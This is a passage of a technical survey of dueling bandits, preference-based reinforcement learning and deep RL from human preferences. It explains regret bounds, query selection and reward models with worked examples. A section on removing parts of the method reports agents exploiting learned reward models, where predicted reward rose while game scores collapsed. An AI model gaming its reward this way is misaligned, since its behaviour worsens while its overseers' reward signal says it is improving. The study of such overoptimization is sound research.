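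For example, take α = 0.51 and round 10,000. An option that has won 40 of 100 comparisons with a rival has an optimistic estimate of 0.40 + 0.22 = 0.62, so it could still be the best. If it had instead won 400 of 1,000, the estimate would be 0.40 + 0.07 = 0.47, and it would be removed from the list. But the added term grows with ln t, so without further comparisons the option would return to the list around round 330 million. The algorithm never rules out an option permanently, but it retests losing options less and less often.

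For α greater than 1, Zoghi and colleagues proved that the expected regret is at most a constant plus

Σ from j = 2 to K of [2α(Δ_j + 4Δ_max)/Δ_j²] ln T,

where Δ_max is the largest gap. This is O(K log T), the same growth as for Interleaved Filter, and it matches the lower bound when all the gaps are equal. The authors call the result surprising, because K options have K(K − 1)/2 separate win rates. For 64 options that is 2,016, which would suggest a bound proportional to K². An earlier version of Relative UCB did have such a bound, as Komiyama, Honda and colleagues note in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015). The improved version mostly compares the other options with the best one once it has found it. The cost of sorting out all the other pairs goes into the constant, which can be large when there are many options.

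Zoghi and colleagues tested the algorithm on sets of 16, 32 and 64 rankers from a standard search dataset. After 4.5 million comparisons, its average regret was less than half that of Condorcet SAVAGE, an earlier algorithm that relies on the same assumption but has a K² log T bound. The regret of Beat the Mean was still growing linearly with the number of rounds. The tests used α = 0.51, which is covered by a separate high-probability bound on regret but not by the bound on expected regret.

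### The smallest possible regret

Komiyama and colleagues worked out the constant in front of log T. To rule out option i, a learner has to see it lose to some option j that really is better. The number of comparisons this takes is about ln T / d(p_ij), where

d(p) = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))

is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability p and a fair coin. Each comparison costs (Δ_i + Δ_j)/2. Choosing the cheapest rival for every inferior option and adding up the costs gives

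R_T / ln T ≥ Σ over i ≥ 2 of min over j that beat i of (Δ_i + Δ_j) / (2 d(p_ij))

in the limit of large T, for any algorithm that does well on every problem with a Condorcet winner. Komiyama and colleagues' own algorithm, RMED, was the first to reach this limit. The limit is the same for algorithms that may assume a complete order among the options, so making this assumption doesn't lower the regret in the long run.

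Comparing a weaker option with the best one is usually the way to rule it out with the least regret, but not always. In one of their examples, option 1 beats each of the other three 60% of the time, while option 2 beats option 3, option 3 beats option 4 and option 4 beats option 2, each 90% of the time. Ruling out option 2 by comparing it with option 1 adds about 2.5 ln T of regret. Comparing it with option 4 adds more regret per round but takes far fewer rounds, so the total is only about 0.27 ln T.

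### Four meanings of "best"

Without a Condorcet winner, the definition of regret no longer works. Zoghi and colleagues tested how often a Condorcet winner exists by drawing subsets from their 64 rankers. The chance was above 97% for every subset size, although a complete order became rare as the subsets grew. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar test with a different set of 136 rankers and a simulated user who looks for general information on a broad topic. There, Condorcet winners quickly became rarer as the number of rankers grew. Whether a Condorcet winner exists may therefore depend on the search engine.

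Dudík and colleagues give an example with five options, shown here as the percentage of comparisons that the row option wins against the column option:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 50 | 75 | 25 | 75 | 2.5 |
| Option 2 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 40 | 75 |
| Option 3 | 75 | 25 | 50 | 40 | 75 |
| Option 4 | 25 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 75 |
| Option 5 | 97.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Every option loses to at least one other, so there is no Condorcet winner. The Copeland winner is the option that beats the most others. Here that is option 4, which beats three. The Borda winner is the option with the highest chance of beating a randomly drawn opponent, which is also option 4, at 54%. The two winners would differ if option 4 beat option 5 only 60% of the time. Option 4 would still be the Copeland winner, but options 2 and 3 would tie for Borda winner.

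The von Neumann winner is a random mixture of options that no single option beats more than half the time. For example, a system that picks option 1, 2 or 3 with a probability of one third each wins 50% of the time against each of these three, 52% against option 4 and 51% against option 5. Dudík and colleagues treat the table as a game in which two players each pick an option and the winner of the comparison gains what the other loses. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every such game has an unbeatable mixture. If a Condorcet winner exists, the mixture consists of that option alone.

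Whether to look for the Condorcet winner or the Borda winner depends on the purpose. Zoghi and colleagues prefer the Condorcet winner because users offered both would choose it, whatever its record against other options. The Borda winner is easier to find because the learner can compare each option with random opponents and treat the results as ordinary rewards, so any standard bandit algorithm will work. A Bradley–Terry model also ranks the Borda winner first if every pair is compared equally often, because the fitted scores are then in the same order as the win counts. Fitted to this table, the model would rank option 4 first, although option 1 beats it three times out of four.

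Dudík and colleagues object that duplicates can change the Copeland and Borda winners. Adding two exact copies of option 1 to the table would make option 3 the Copeland winner and option 5, previously last on average, the Borda winner. The von Neumann mixture would only split option 1's one-third probability among the three identical options. Although the mixture chooses at random, it never contained more than five options, and usually had one or three, in over a million tables that Dudík and colleagues drew from their search data. It included a Copeland winner in more than 99.9% of them, so conflicts like the one in the table are rare in that setting.

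A learner can also aim directly for the Copeland winner. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues proved O(K log T) bounds on regret measured against that winner in *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015), without assuming that a Condorcet winner exists.

### Large sets of options

Treating each ranker as a separate option doesn't work when a ranker has hundreds of adjustable weights, so Yue and Joachims proposed Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent. The algorithm shifts the current weights by a small step in a random direction and compares the resulting ranker with the current one. If the shifted ranker wins, the current weights move in that direction. Otherwise they stay the same. Yue and Joachims tested the method with simulated users on rankers with 367 weights.

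Their theorem assumes that each setting w has a hidden value v(w), that the function v has a single peak and curves downward everywhere, and that the chance of w beating w′ depends smoothly on v(w) − v(w′). If that dependence is logistic, the win probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model. The expected regret, defined here as the sum of the two gaps, is at most 2λ_T T^(3/4) √(26RdL), where d is the number of weights, R limits their size, L limits how quickly the win rates change, and λ_T approaches 1 as the number of rounds T grows. Halving the bound on average regret per round therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds.

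The best choice can also depend on the query. In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner sees a context, such as the query or a description of the user, before it picks two actions. Dudík and colleagues look for a policy that does well across contexts. Two policies can be compared just as two options are, by drawing a random context and comparing the actions the policies choose. This gives an enormous table of win rates between policies, and its von Neumann winner is a random mixture of policies.

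Their first algorithm builds on "sparring" from Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*. Two ordinary bandit algorithms each pick one of the two actions to compare. The one whose action wins gets a reward of 1 and the other gets −1, so each learns to beat the other. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is O(√(KT ln(N/δ))), where K is the number of actions and N the number of policies. Because N appears only inside a logarithm, going from a million policies to a trillion increases the bound by less than 50%. But the algorithm tracks every policy separately, so its running time and memory grow in proportion to N.

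Dudík and colleagues' other two algorithms avoid this problem. They compare random pairs of actions for a while, then use a standard classification program to compute an approximate von Neumann winner from the results. Their regret bound is weaker, O(K^(2/3) T^(2/3) (ln(N/δ))^(1/3)). Dudík and colleagues note that companies often prefer fixed exploration plans because their systems can't change which comparisons to make while running.

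The sparring bound holds even if an adversary changes the win rates from round to round. *A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits* (Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot, 2016) studied changing values without contexts and proved an upper bound of O(√(K ln(K) T)) and a lower bound of Ω(√(KT)). Allowing for such changes makes regret grow with √T, rather than the ln T achievable when win rates are fixed. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000, while ln T is about 14.

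### Search engines and language models

A search engine that learns from its users can show them far fewer bad results. Komiyama and colleagues give estimated win rates for six rankers from the search engine of arXiv, an archive of scientific papers. The best one beats the others 55%, 55%, 54%, 61% and 61% of the time. Comparing random pairs would add 0.06 to the regret per search, or 60,000 over a million searches. The formula for the smallest possible regret over T searches gives about 20.7 ln T, or roughly 290 for a million searches, though it describes the long run and is only a rough guide at that point. With ten times as many searches, the regret from random pairs would rise to 600,000, while the formula's result would rise by only about 48.

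In the same data, the third ranker beats the fourth 54% of the time and the fourth beats the fifth 54% of the time, but the third beats the fifth only 51% of the time. If these estimates are accurate, they violate strong transitivity, so the guarantee for Interleaved Filter does not apply. The guarantee for Relative UCB still applies because it requires a weaker assumption, that a Condorcet winner exists, and the data have one.

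A language model has far more options than a search engine. Ailon and colleagues consider six options realistic for a search engine, whereas a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces can write about 10^470 different texts of 100 pieces. With K that large, the bounds above exceed the worst regret a learner could have, so they guarantee nothing. The bound for Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent does not contain K, but a neural network's quality is not a single-peaked function of its weights. Even if it were, the bound would become informative only after about 10^22 comparisons for a network with a billion weights and R and L both equal to 1.

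Dueling bandit algorithms also rely on comparing the same pair repeatedly, often hundreds or thousands of times. RLHF instead relies on the reward model to generalize from one text to another, which the dueling bandit theorems don't cover. Theorists later proved regret bounds for RLHF under other assumptions.

Poor results also harm a search engine's users, whereas a paid annotator does the same job for the same fee whether the answers are good or bad. Yue and colleagues discuss a tournament method that finds the best option with few comparisons but can have very high regret, because it may take a long time to decide between two almost equally bad options. That would be a serious flaw in a search engine. For developers who collect comparisons before releasing a model, the number of comparisons and the quality of the final model matter most, so sample complexity is a more useful measure than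 regret. Chatbot Arena is closer to a search engine in this respect, since bad answers can put its visitors off.

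## Preference-based reinforcement learning before deep networks

A doctor treating cancer with chemotherapy must choose a dose every month. A high dose shrinks the tumor but harms the patient, and each dose affects which later doses make sense. In 2009 Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng simulated this problem and trained a policy with ordinary reinforcement learning. Their reward function needed four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for a patient's death, and they noticed that these numbers strongly influenced the results.

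Cheng and colleagues objected that −60 is arbitrary, while anyone can say that survival is better than death. They replaced the reward with a rule for comparing two courses of treatment. If the patient survives only one of them, that one is better. If the patient survives both, one is better when it has a lower peak toxicity and a smaller final tumor. Otherwise the rule usually leaves the two unranked. A numerical reward can't do this, because it ranks every pair of treatments. The rule still contains some value judgments, since it counts peak toxicity but not how long the toxicity lasts.

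### Ranking actions by simulation

Cheng and colleagues' algorithm starts with a random policy and improves it in rounds:

1. Pick a set of sample states, such as patients with different tumor sizes and toxicity levels.
2. From each state, simulate every possible first dose, followed by the doses that the current policy would choose. Researchers call these simulated continuations rollouts.
3. Compare rollouts that start with different doses. If one dose wins significantly more often than another, record that it is better in that state.
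4. For every pair of doses, train a classifier that predicts which one is better in a given state. The new policy adds up the classifiers' votes and picks the dose with the highest total.
5. Repeat with the new policy until it stops changing or ten rounds have passed.

If the votes are predicted win rates, step 4 picks the Borda winner among the doses.

The cancer test used four doses. For each of the six possible pairs of doses, the algorithm compared ten pairs of rollouts, or 60 per state. With 1,000 simulated patients, that makes 60,000 comparisons per round if each patient supplies one state. A program applied the rule to make these comparisons, which were too many for a person to judge. On 200 new simulated patients, the learned policy had a significantly lower death rate than random dosing or any of the four fixed doses.

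Comparisons also helped on tasks that already had a numerical reward. Cheng and colleagues used two standard ones, balancing a pole on a cart and "mountain car", in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. An earlier algorithm learned from a state only if one action was significantly better than all the others. With nine possible actions, 27% of the states in the pole task and 15% in mountain car met this condition. Pairwise comparisons provided training data from 78% and 54% of the states, and the algorithm that used them found an adequate policy more often.

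### Learning a utility and choosing the next query

This approach needs a simulator that can restart from any state. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wanted to train swarms of small robots, for which good simulators are hard to build. The computation needed for simulation grows faster than the swarm, and manufacturing differences make each robot behave a little differently. The designer may know what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do, and so can neither demonstrate the behavior nor write a reward for it. But the designer can watch two attempts and say which is better. Akrour and colleagues aimed to train the robots with a few dozen to a couple hundred such judgments.

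In their method, the robot carries out a policy, and an expert ranks the result against earlier attempts. The algorithm uses these rankings to learn a utility function that scores each trajectory. It then searches for a policy that has high estimated utility but differs from the earlier ones, and the robot tries that policy next.

The algorithm describes a trajectory by grouping similar sensor and motor readings into clusters and recording the share of time the robot spent in each. The utility is a weighted sum of these shares. If "near a wall" has weight −1 and "in the open" has weight 2, a robot that spends 70% of its time near a wall and the rest in the open scores −0.7 + 0.6 = −0.1, while one that spends 40% near a wall and the rest in the open scores −0.4 + 1.2 = 0.8. Akrour and colleagues scored behavior instead of the policy's parameters because a tiny change in a neural network's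 weights can make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle, which may change everything it does afterwards.

The algorithm chooses the weights to minimize the sum of max(0, 1 − gap) over the compared pairs, plus a penalty on large weights, where the gap is the utility of the better trajectory minus that of the worse one. A pair's loss is zero once its gap reaches 1, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(gap), keeps shrinking as the gap grows but never reaches zero.

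A year later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, introduced a more principled way of choosing what to show the expert. Their criterion is the expected utility of selection, which they adapted from research on recommender systems. For a new trajectory u and the best one so far, u*, it is

EUS(u) = E_w[max(w·u, w·u*)],

where w·u is the utility of u under the weights w, and E_w is the average over all weights that fit the expert's rankings so far.

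Suppose two utility functions are equally likely, and the best trajectory so far scores 5 under both. Candidate A scores 6 under both, so its EUS is 6. Candidate B scores 9 under one function and 1 under the other. Its average score is 5, but its EUS is (9 + 5)/2 = 7, because the expert will keep the old trajectory if B is worse. Candidate C scores 5.1 under the first function and −20 under the second. The expert's choice between C and the old trajectory would reveal as much about the right utility function as the choice involving B, but C's EUS is only 5.05, because C is at best slightly better than the old trajectory. The criterion therefore favors queries that could lead to a much better policy over those that only make the utility estimate more accurate.

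Averaging over all possible weights takes too much computation, so APRIL fits the weights only twice for each simulated trajectory, once as if it had won the comparison and once as if it had lost. It then weights the two cases by how easily each fits the earlier rankings. This approximation lacks the exact criterion's guarantee of near-optimal queries.

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on mountain car and a 12-month version of the cancer problem, using neural-network policies with 37 and 397 weights. After about 15 comparisons on each task, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning needed only two rounds on the cancer task and about seven on mountain car, but it started from a good demonstration, while APRIL received one bit of information per trajectory.

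A program simulated the expert in both tests. For cancer, it preferred the treatment that ended with the lower sum of tumor size and toxicity. This sum is effectively a numerical reward, with the kind of arbitrary trade-off that Cheng and colleagues had wanted to avoid. The test shows that APRIL can recover a consistent goal from very few comparisons, but a doctor's judgments might be less consistent.

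Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) modelled such inconsistency in *Programming by Feedback*. They expected people to be least reliable at the beginning of training, when every attempt looks equally bad, and at the end, when the attempts are almost equally good. In their model, a user never makes a mistake if the gap in utility exceeds a threshold δ. Below the threshold, the chance of a correct answer rises linearly from 50% at a gap of zero. With δ = 1, a gap of 0.5 gives 75%. Since δ is unknown, the algorithm averages over all values from zero to a chosen maximum. One wrong answer therefore doesn't rule out the true utility function unless the gap exceeds that maximum. Akrour and colleagues reported that the method needed only a handful of interactions on benchmark problems, and also used it to program a Nao humanoid robot.

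### Short clips and a belief about policies

APRIL's expert has to watch whole trajectories. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), showed the expert two short clips that start from the same state. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the clip that is closer to what this policy would have done. If d_A and d_B are the expected distances of clips A and B from the target policy's behavior, the expert picks A with probability

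Φ((d_B − d_A)/σ),

where σ is the amount of noise and Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. This is Thurstone's curve instead of the logistic one.

The algorithm keeps a posterior distribution, which is the probability that each policy is the target, given the expert's answers so far. For example, suppose two candidate policies are equally probable at first and σ = 1. If the first is the target, clip A is closer by 1 and the expert picks it 84% of the time. If the second is the target, clip B is closer by 0.5 and the expert picks A 31% of the time. When the expert picks A, the first policy's probability rises to 0.84/(0.84 + 0.31), or 73%. Real policies have too many settings to list, so the algorithm draws a large sample from the posterior and uses the most probable policy in it.

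Wilson and colleagues compared two ways to choose queries. Query by disagreement draws two policies from the posterior and shows the expert their clips if the policies behave differently enough. Expected belief change generates many possible queries and picks the one whose answer would, on average, change the posterior most. It was slightly better on three of four tasks, but about ten times slower.

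The tasks were mountain car, balancing a pole on a cart, balancing a bicycle, and swinging a two-link robot into a handstand. The policies had between 12 and 100 parameters. The algorithm learned the target policy in all four tasks, even with random queries. In mountain car, 50 queries chosen by expected belief change worked as well as more than 500 random ones, because random policies often produced clips that looked nearly the same. Careful selection helped very little on the bicycle or in the handstand, where 25 random queries were enough. How much selection helped therefore depended heavily on how often random clips showed a clear difference.

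In these experiments too, a program gave the answers, using the same formula that the algorithm assumed. The results therefore show that the method works when its model of the expert is right. A real person might prefer a clip that reaches the goal by an unusual route, even if they would have acted very differently.

### Policies, preference relations and utilities

Wirth and colleagues, in their survey, sort preference-based methods by what they learn from the comparisons. Wilson and colleagues' method learns a policy directly, as does one that Róbert Busa-Fekete and colleagues developed in 2013 and 2014. The latter method treats whole policies as the options in a dueling bandit problem. It needs no measure of distance between trajectories, but it must collect new comparisons for every pair of policies.

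Cheng and colleagues' algorithm learns a preference relation, a model of which actions are better than others in each state, and doesn't require every pair of actions to be comparable. But it uses a separate classifier for each pair, so 17 actions require 136 classifiers, and the method is impractical when there are very many actions.

Akrour and colleagues learn a utility, as RLHF does when it trains a reward model. The algorithm can then score new trajectories without asking people for more preferences. However, errors in the utility carry over to the policy, and a single number can't represent cases where Cheng and colleagues' rule ranks neither option above the other.

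Researchers didn't agree on a formula for fitting the utility. The survey lists seven, and the logistic one appears on its own only in Christiano and colleagues (2017). *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) had combined it with a simple right-or-wrong score. Learning a utility from comparisons was thus well established before the Bradley–Terry formula became the usual way to do it.

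### Credit assignment

A preference for one trajectory over another doesn't show which step made the difference. This is the credit assignment problem. Cheng and colleagues avoid it by starting their rollouts in the same state and following the same policy after the first action, so any consistent difference must come from that action. This requires a very large number of comparisons.

Another solution is to assume that the utility of a trajectory is the sum of the utilities of its steps. For example, a robot carrying a cup of coffee might move forward, pause or tilt the cup at each step, with utilities f, p and t respectively. If someone prefers moving forward three times to moving forward, pausing and then tilting, subtracting the shared step gives 2f > p + t, so pausing, tilting or both must be worse than moving forward. If the person also prefers moving forward twice and then pausing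 to moving forward twice and then tilting, then p > t. Together, the two preferences imply that f > t, so tilting is the worst of the three, but they don't show whether pausing is worse than moving forward.

The assumption fails when a person's judgment depends on more than a sum of scores. For example, Cheng and colleagues' rule for cancer treatments uses peak toxicity, which is a maximum over the months. A sum of monthly scores can't capture it unless the description of each state includes the highest toxicity so far. According to Wirth and colleagues, some later methods made the stronger assumption that every step contributes equally, which reduces the number of comparisons but is wrong for many tasks.

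When people compare short clips, fewer steps could be responsible for their preference. Akrour and colleagues noted in *APRIL* that an expert may dislike only a fragment of a trajectory, and suggested learning preferences about fragments as future work. But a clip can be too short to show the consequences of an action. Wilson and colleagues used clips of 10 or 20 steps for most tasks but 300 for the bicycle task, where 300 steps cover only a few seconds of riding.

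A parallel line of work used direct ratings instead of comparisons. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed TAMER, in which a person gives positive or negative feedback while the agent acts. The system learns a reward for each combination of state and action, and spreads the credit over recent steps because people take a moment to react.

### Small problems and simulated judges

Most of these methods worked only on small problems. Wirth and colleagues write that searching directly for a good policy usually works only when it has fewer than about a hundred parameters. Most utility functions used features that a designer had chosen in advance. Akrour and colleagues avoided this by using clusters, but the number of clusters grows exponentially as they become finer. Many methods also needed a model of how actions change the state. In 2016, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann introduced a method that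 did not need such a model and still learned from few preferences.

Some work involved real people. Wirth and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Andras Kupcsik and others in which a robot arm learned to hand a bottle to a person who was sitting, walking or running. The person compared handovers and could also rate them from 1 to 10. Performance stopped improving after about 80 policy updates, but Wirth and colleagues could not determine how many comparisons this took or how close the result was to the best possible. The evidence that a few dozen comparisons are enough therefore comes mainly from experiments in which programs judged consistently or made errors of a known kind.

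Fitting a utility to comparisons and then maximizing it does not require hand-coded features or small policies, and neither does using short clips. Christiano and colleagues later combined both with deep networks. In principle, choosing informative queries does not require such features or policies either, but the methods used in APRIL and by Wilson and colleagues need many fits or samples, which would take a lot of computation for a large network.

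Query selection remained common in robotics, where *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) provided a software library for it. It was also applied to text before RLHF was. *APRIL* (2018), a different system from the earlier one of the same name, learned to write summaries in two phases. It first chose pairs of summaries for a user to compare and fitted a ranking function to the answers, then trained a policy against that function with reinforcement learning. An earlier method had discarded each comparison after a single update, whereas the ranking function could draw on all of them.

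## Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences (2017)

A deep network can need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice to learn a task by reinforcement learning, far more than people can watch. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had people judge less than 1% of an agent's behavior. They trained a reward model on these judgments and used it to reward everything else the agent did.

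### Three processes at once

The method uses two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and runs three processes in parallel:

1. The policy acts in a game or a physics simulator. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of trajectory segments, which are short stretches of this behavior, and shows them to a person as clips of one to two seconds. The person chooses the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
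3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and the policy switches to the updated version.

Because the reward model keeps changing during training, Christiano and colleagues used policy gradient algorithms, which directly raise the probability of actions that led to more reward and had worked well with changing rewards in earlier work. On the robot tasks, they took a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy so that the reward model would be usable from the start. They then requested new comparisons less and less often as training went on, so that the reward model could also learn about behavior that only a better policy produces.

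The researchers wanted the agent to learn its goal only from comparisons, so they blacked out the score on the Atari screen. They also kept episodes running after a robot fell over, because ending them would have revealed that falling is bad.

### From choices to rewards

The reward model predicts a reward r̂ for every step. The chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

P = σ(sum of r̂ over clip 1 − sum of r̂ over clip 2).

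This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with a clip's total reward as its score. An Atari clip has 25 steps. If the predicted rewards average 0.10 per step in one clip and 0.02 in the other, the totals are 2.5 and 0.5, and the formula gives the first clip an 88% chance of being preferred. Summing over steps deals with credit assignment, as in some earlier methods, but it ignores the order of events within a clip. A tie counts as half a vote for each side, and the program discards pairs marked "can't tell".

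Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted chance to 0.9P + 0.05. The 88% becomes 84%, and no prediction can go below 5% or above 95%. Under the plain formula, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between two clips grows, but a person can press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. If someone picks a clip that scores 10 points lower than the other, the loss is 10 under the plain formula and 3 under the adjusted one, so a single mistake distorts the reward model much less. *Programming by Feedback* instead assumes that users never make a mistake once the gap is large enough.

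The 10% chance of a random answer was a reasonable guess. It implies mistakes on 5% of clear-cut pairs, because half of the random answers are right by luck. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by an overlapping team, found that contractors mislabeled between 5% and 10% of pairs.

The reward model is an average of three networks, each fitted to its own random resample of the comparisons. To choose queries, the program draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and keeps those for which the three networks' predictions differ most.

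### What changed from earlier methods

Christiano and colleagues describe their approach as basically the same as that of Akrour and colleagues, who also fitted a utility to comparisons and then maximized it. The main change was scale. The earlier tasks had at most four degrees of freedom or a small set of states, while the new ones included simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and games played from pixels alone. Akrour and colleagues also had experts judge whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, which let them collect about 100 times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time.

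Christiano and colleagues followed Wilson and colleagues in using clips, but their clips generally started from different states, so a person might be comparing a robot that was already upright with one still on the ground. Christiano and colleagues also used human judges instead of the programs in Wilson and colleagues' tests, and chose tasks that were much harder to learn than those in the work on TAMER.

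Query selection became cruder than in *APRIL*, which chose queries by how much the answer could improve the policy. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they would ideally do something similar, but they chose queries by how much their reward predictors disagreed and left the better criterion to future work.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons per task were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the true reward. The researchers also tested synthetic labels, for which a program always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic labels and equally efficient, depending on the task. They were more efficient only on the Ant task, which used a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

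Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but never matched it on Breakout and Space Invaders. With 5,500 human labels, the agent usually performed about as well as with 5,500 synthetic labels, or slightly worse. On the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels outperformed one trained on the true score, because an agent that drives at random rarely overtakes other cars, while people rewarded any progress toward overtaking.

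In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid to change the color of its tiles. The agent never learned to beat the first level with human labels. With synthetic labels, it eventually performed almost as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, so the problem was probably the human judgments. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of the game are confusing. Ibarz and colleagues later found that people's labels for Qbert didn't capture whether the agent had covered one tile or two in a clip, although the learned reward tracked the game's score over 1,000 steps.

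The method's purpose was to teach behavior for which nobody has a reward function. A one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300.

The researchers themselves labeled these three new behaviors and two of the eight standard robot tasks. The evidence that non-experts can teach an agent therefore comes from tasks with a known reward. For these tasks, contractors received a short guide to good and bad behavior, which for Hopper put moving to the right first and height second. Each result with human labels comes from a single run.

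### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues repeated the experiments with parts of the method removed, using synthetic labels. Choosing queries by disagreement was worse than choosing them at random on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from it, and they dropped the three-network average because it slowed training. Selecting queries carefully had helped Wilson and colleagues in mountain car, but their criterion took more computation and their policy was much smaller.

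Collecting all the labels at the start hurt performance more. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. Early clips show only what an early policy does. A reward model trained on them captures part of the goal, and a policy that maximizes that part can reach situations that nobody has judged.

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a better reward model would solve this problem. They froze reward models from the end of successful runs and trained new agents against them from scratch. This did not work significantly better than training the agent and reward model together in any game, and it worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. This is an early example of overoptimization, in which further training against a reward model raises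 the predicted reward but makes the behavior worse. When labeling continued during training, such drops were only temporary, because annotators could mark down an exploit once it appeared in the clips.

Clips also worked much better than single frames on the robot tasks. A longer clip was more helpful than a shorter one, though less helpful per frame. Making clips shorter than one or two seconds saved almost no labeling time, because people first had to work out what was going on.

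Comparisons can't help if the agent never does anything worth preferring. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are rare and hard to find, Ibarz and colleagues saw no progress from comparisons alone. They therefore trained the agent to imitate an expert player before training it with comparisons, the same order as in standard RLHF. With about 1,000 comparisons, mostly synthetic, combining the two beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

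### $36 of labels and $25 of computing

Christiano and colleagues argued that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, because labeling and computing costs were already similar. An Atari run took about a day and cost about $25 on a rented machine with one graphics processor. Labeling 5,000 pairs took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. The shorter conference version of the paper omits this argument.

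Even on these figures, the argument is only partly right. Labels made up 59% of the total cost, so halving their number would have saved 30%, more than halving the computing would have. But even free labels would have cut the bill by only a little more than half.

The ceiling on savings from using fewer labels mostly disappears when experts do the labeling. At $100 an hour, the same five hours would cost $500, or 20 times as much as the computing, and halving the number of labels would save almost half the total. Harder judgments also take longer. The contractors needed three to five seconds per pair, but if experts needed five minutes to check two technical answers, 5,000 pairs would take about 417 hours and cost about $42,000. Computing for a large model can also cost far more than $25, so the argument could hold for experts if labeling and computing costs grew together. The Atari figures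 don't show that they do, and the figures cover a single run of a method that needed no specialist knowledge.

### Do people add up rewards?

The formula for comparing clips uses only the rewards inside each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argued that people don't judge this way. In one of its examples, the first clip ends with a car speeding toward a brick wall it hasn't yet hit. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the first has the higher total reward, but most people would probably prefer the second.

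They proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behavior. If chance plays no role, this is

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)],

where V is the total reward that an optimal policy would collect from a given state onward. The chance that clip 1 wins is σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1).

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its goal. In one clip, it takes two steps toward the goal, losing 2 points and ending three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In a second clip, it takes two steps away from the goal, also losing 2 points but ending seven steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips total −2 points, so the summed-reward formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, while the regret formula gives the first clip a 98% chance. When chance plays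 a role, the definition of regret uses expected outcomes, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules and rewards of a game in which a delivery van drives across a grid, then asked them to compare short routes. They collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had understood the task. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model gave people's actual choices a probability of roughly 57%, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model and 50% for a coin flip. The regret model described people's preferences better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

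With about 180 or more preferences, both models always led to nearly optimal driving, but with fewer than 100, the regret model succeeded more often. The comparison somewhat favored the summed-reward model, because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of pairs specifically to help it. Without that batch, the summed-reward model did worse than driving at random.

They also proved that unlimited preferences generated by regret determine which policies are best, whereas preferences generated by summed reward sometimes don't. For example, adding 2 points to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted preferences between clips of equal length. But it turns the robot's penalty of 1 point per step into a reward of 1 point, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing variable-length episodes, though their stated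 reason was that episode endings reveal information about the task.

### Why the formula worked anyway

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why the 2017 method worked so well even if people judge by regret. A reward model fitted to such judgments learns the negative of each step's regret. In the robot example, a step toward the goal gets 0 and a step away gets −2. An agent that maximizes the sum of these numbers still heads for the goal, and it learns faster because the reward for each step immediately indicates whether the step was good.

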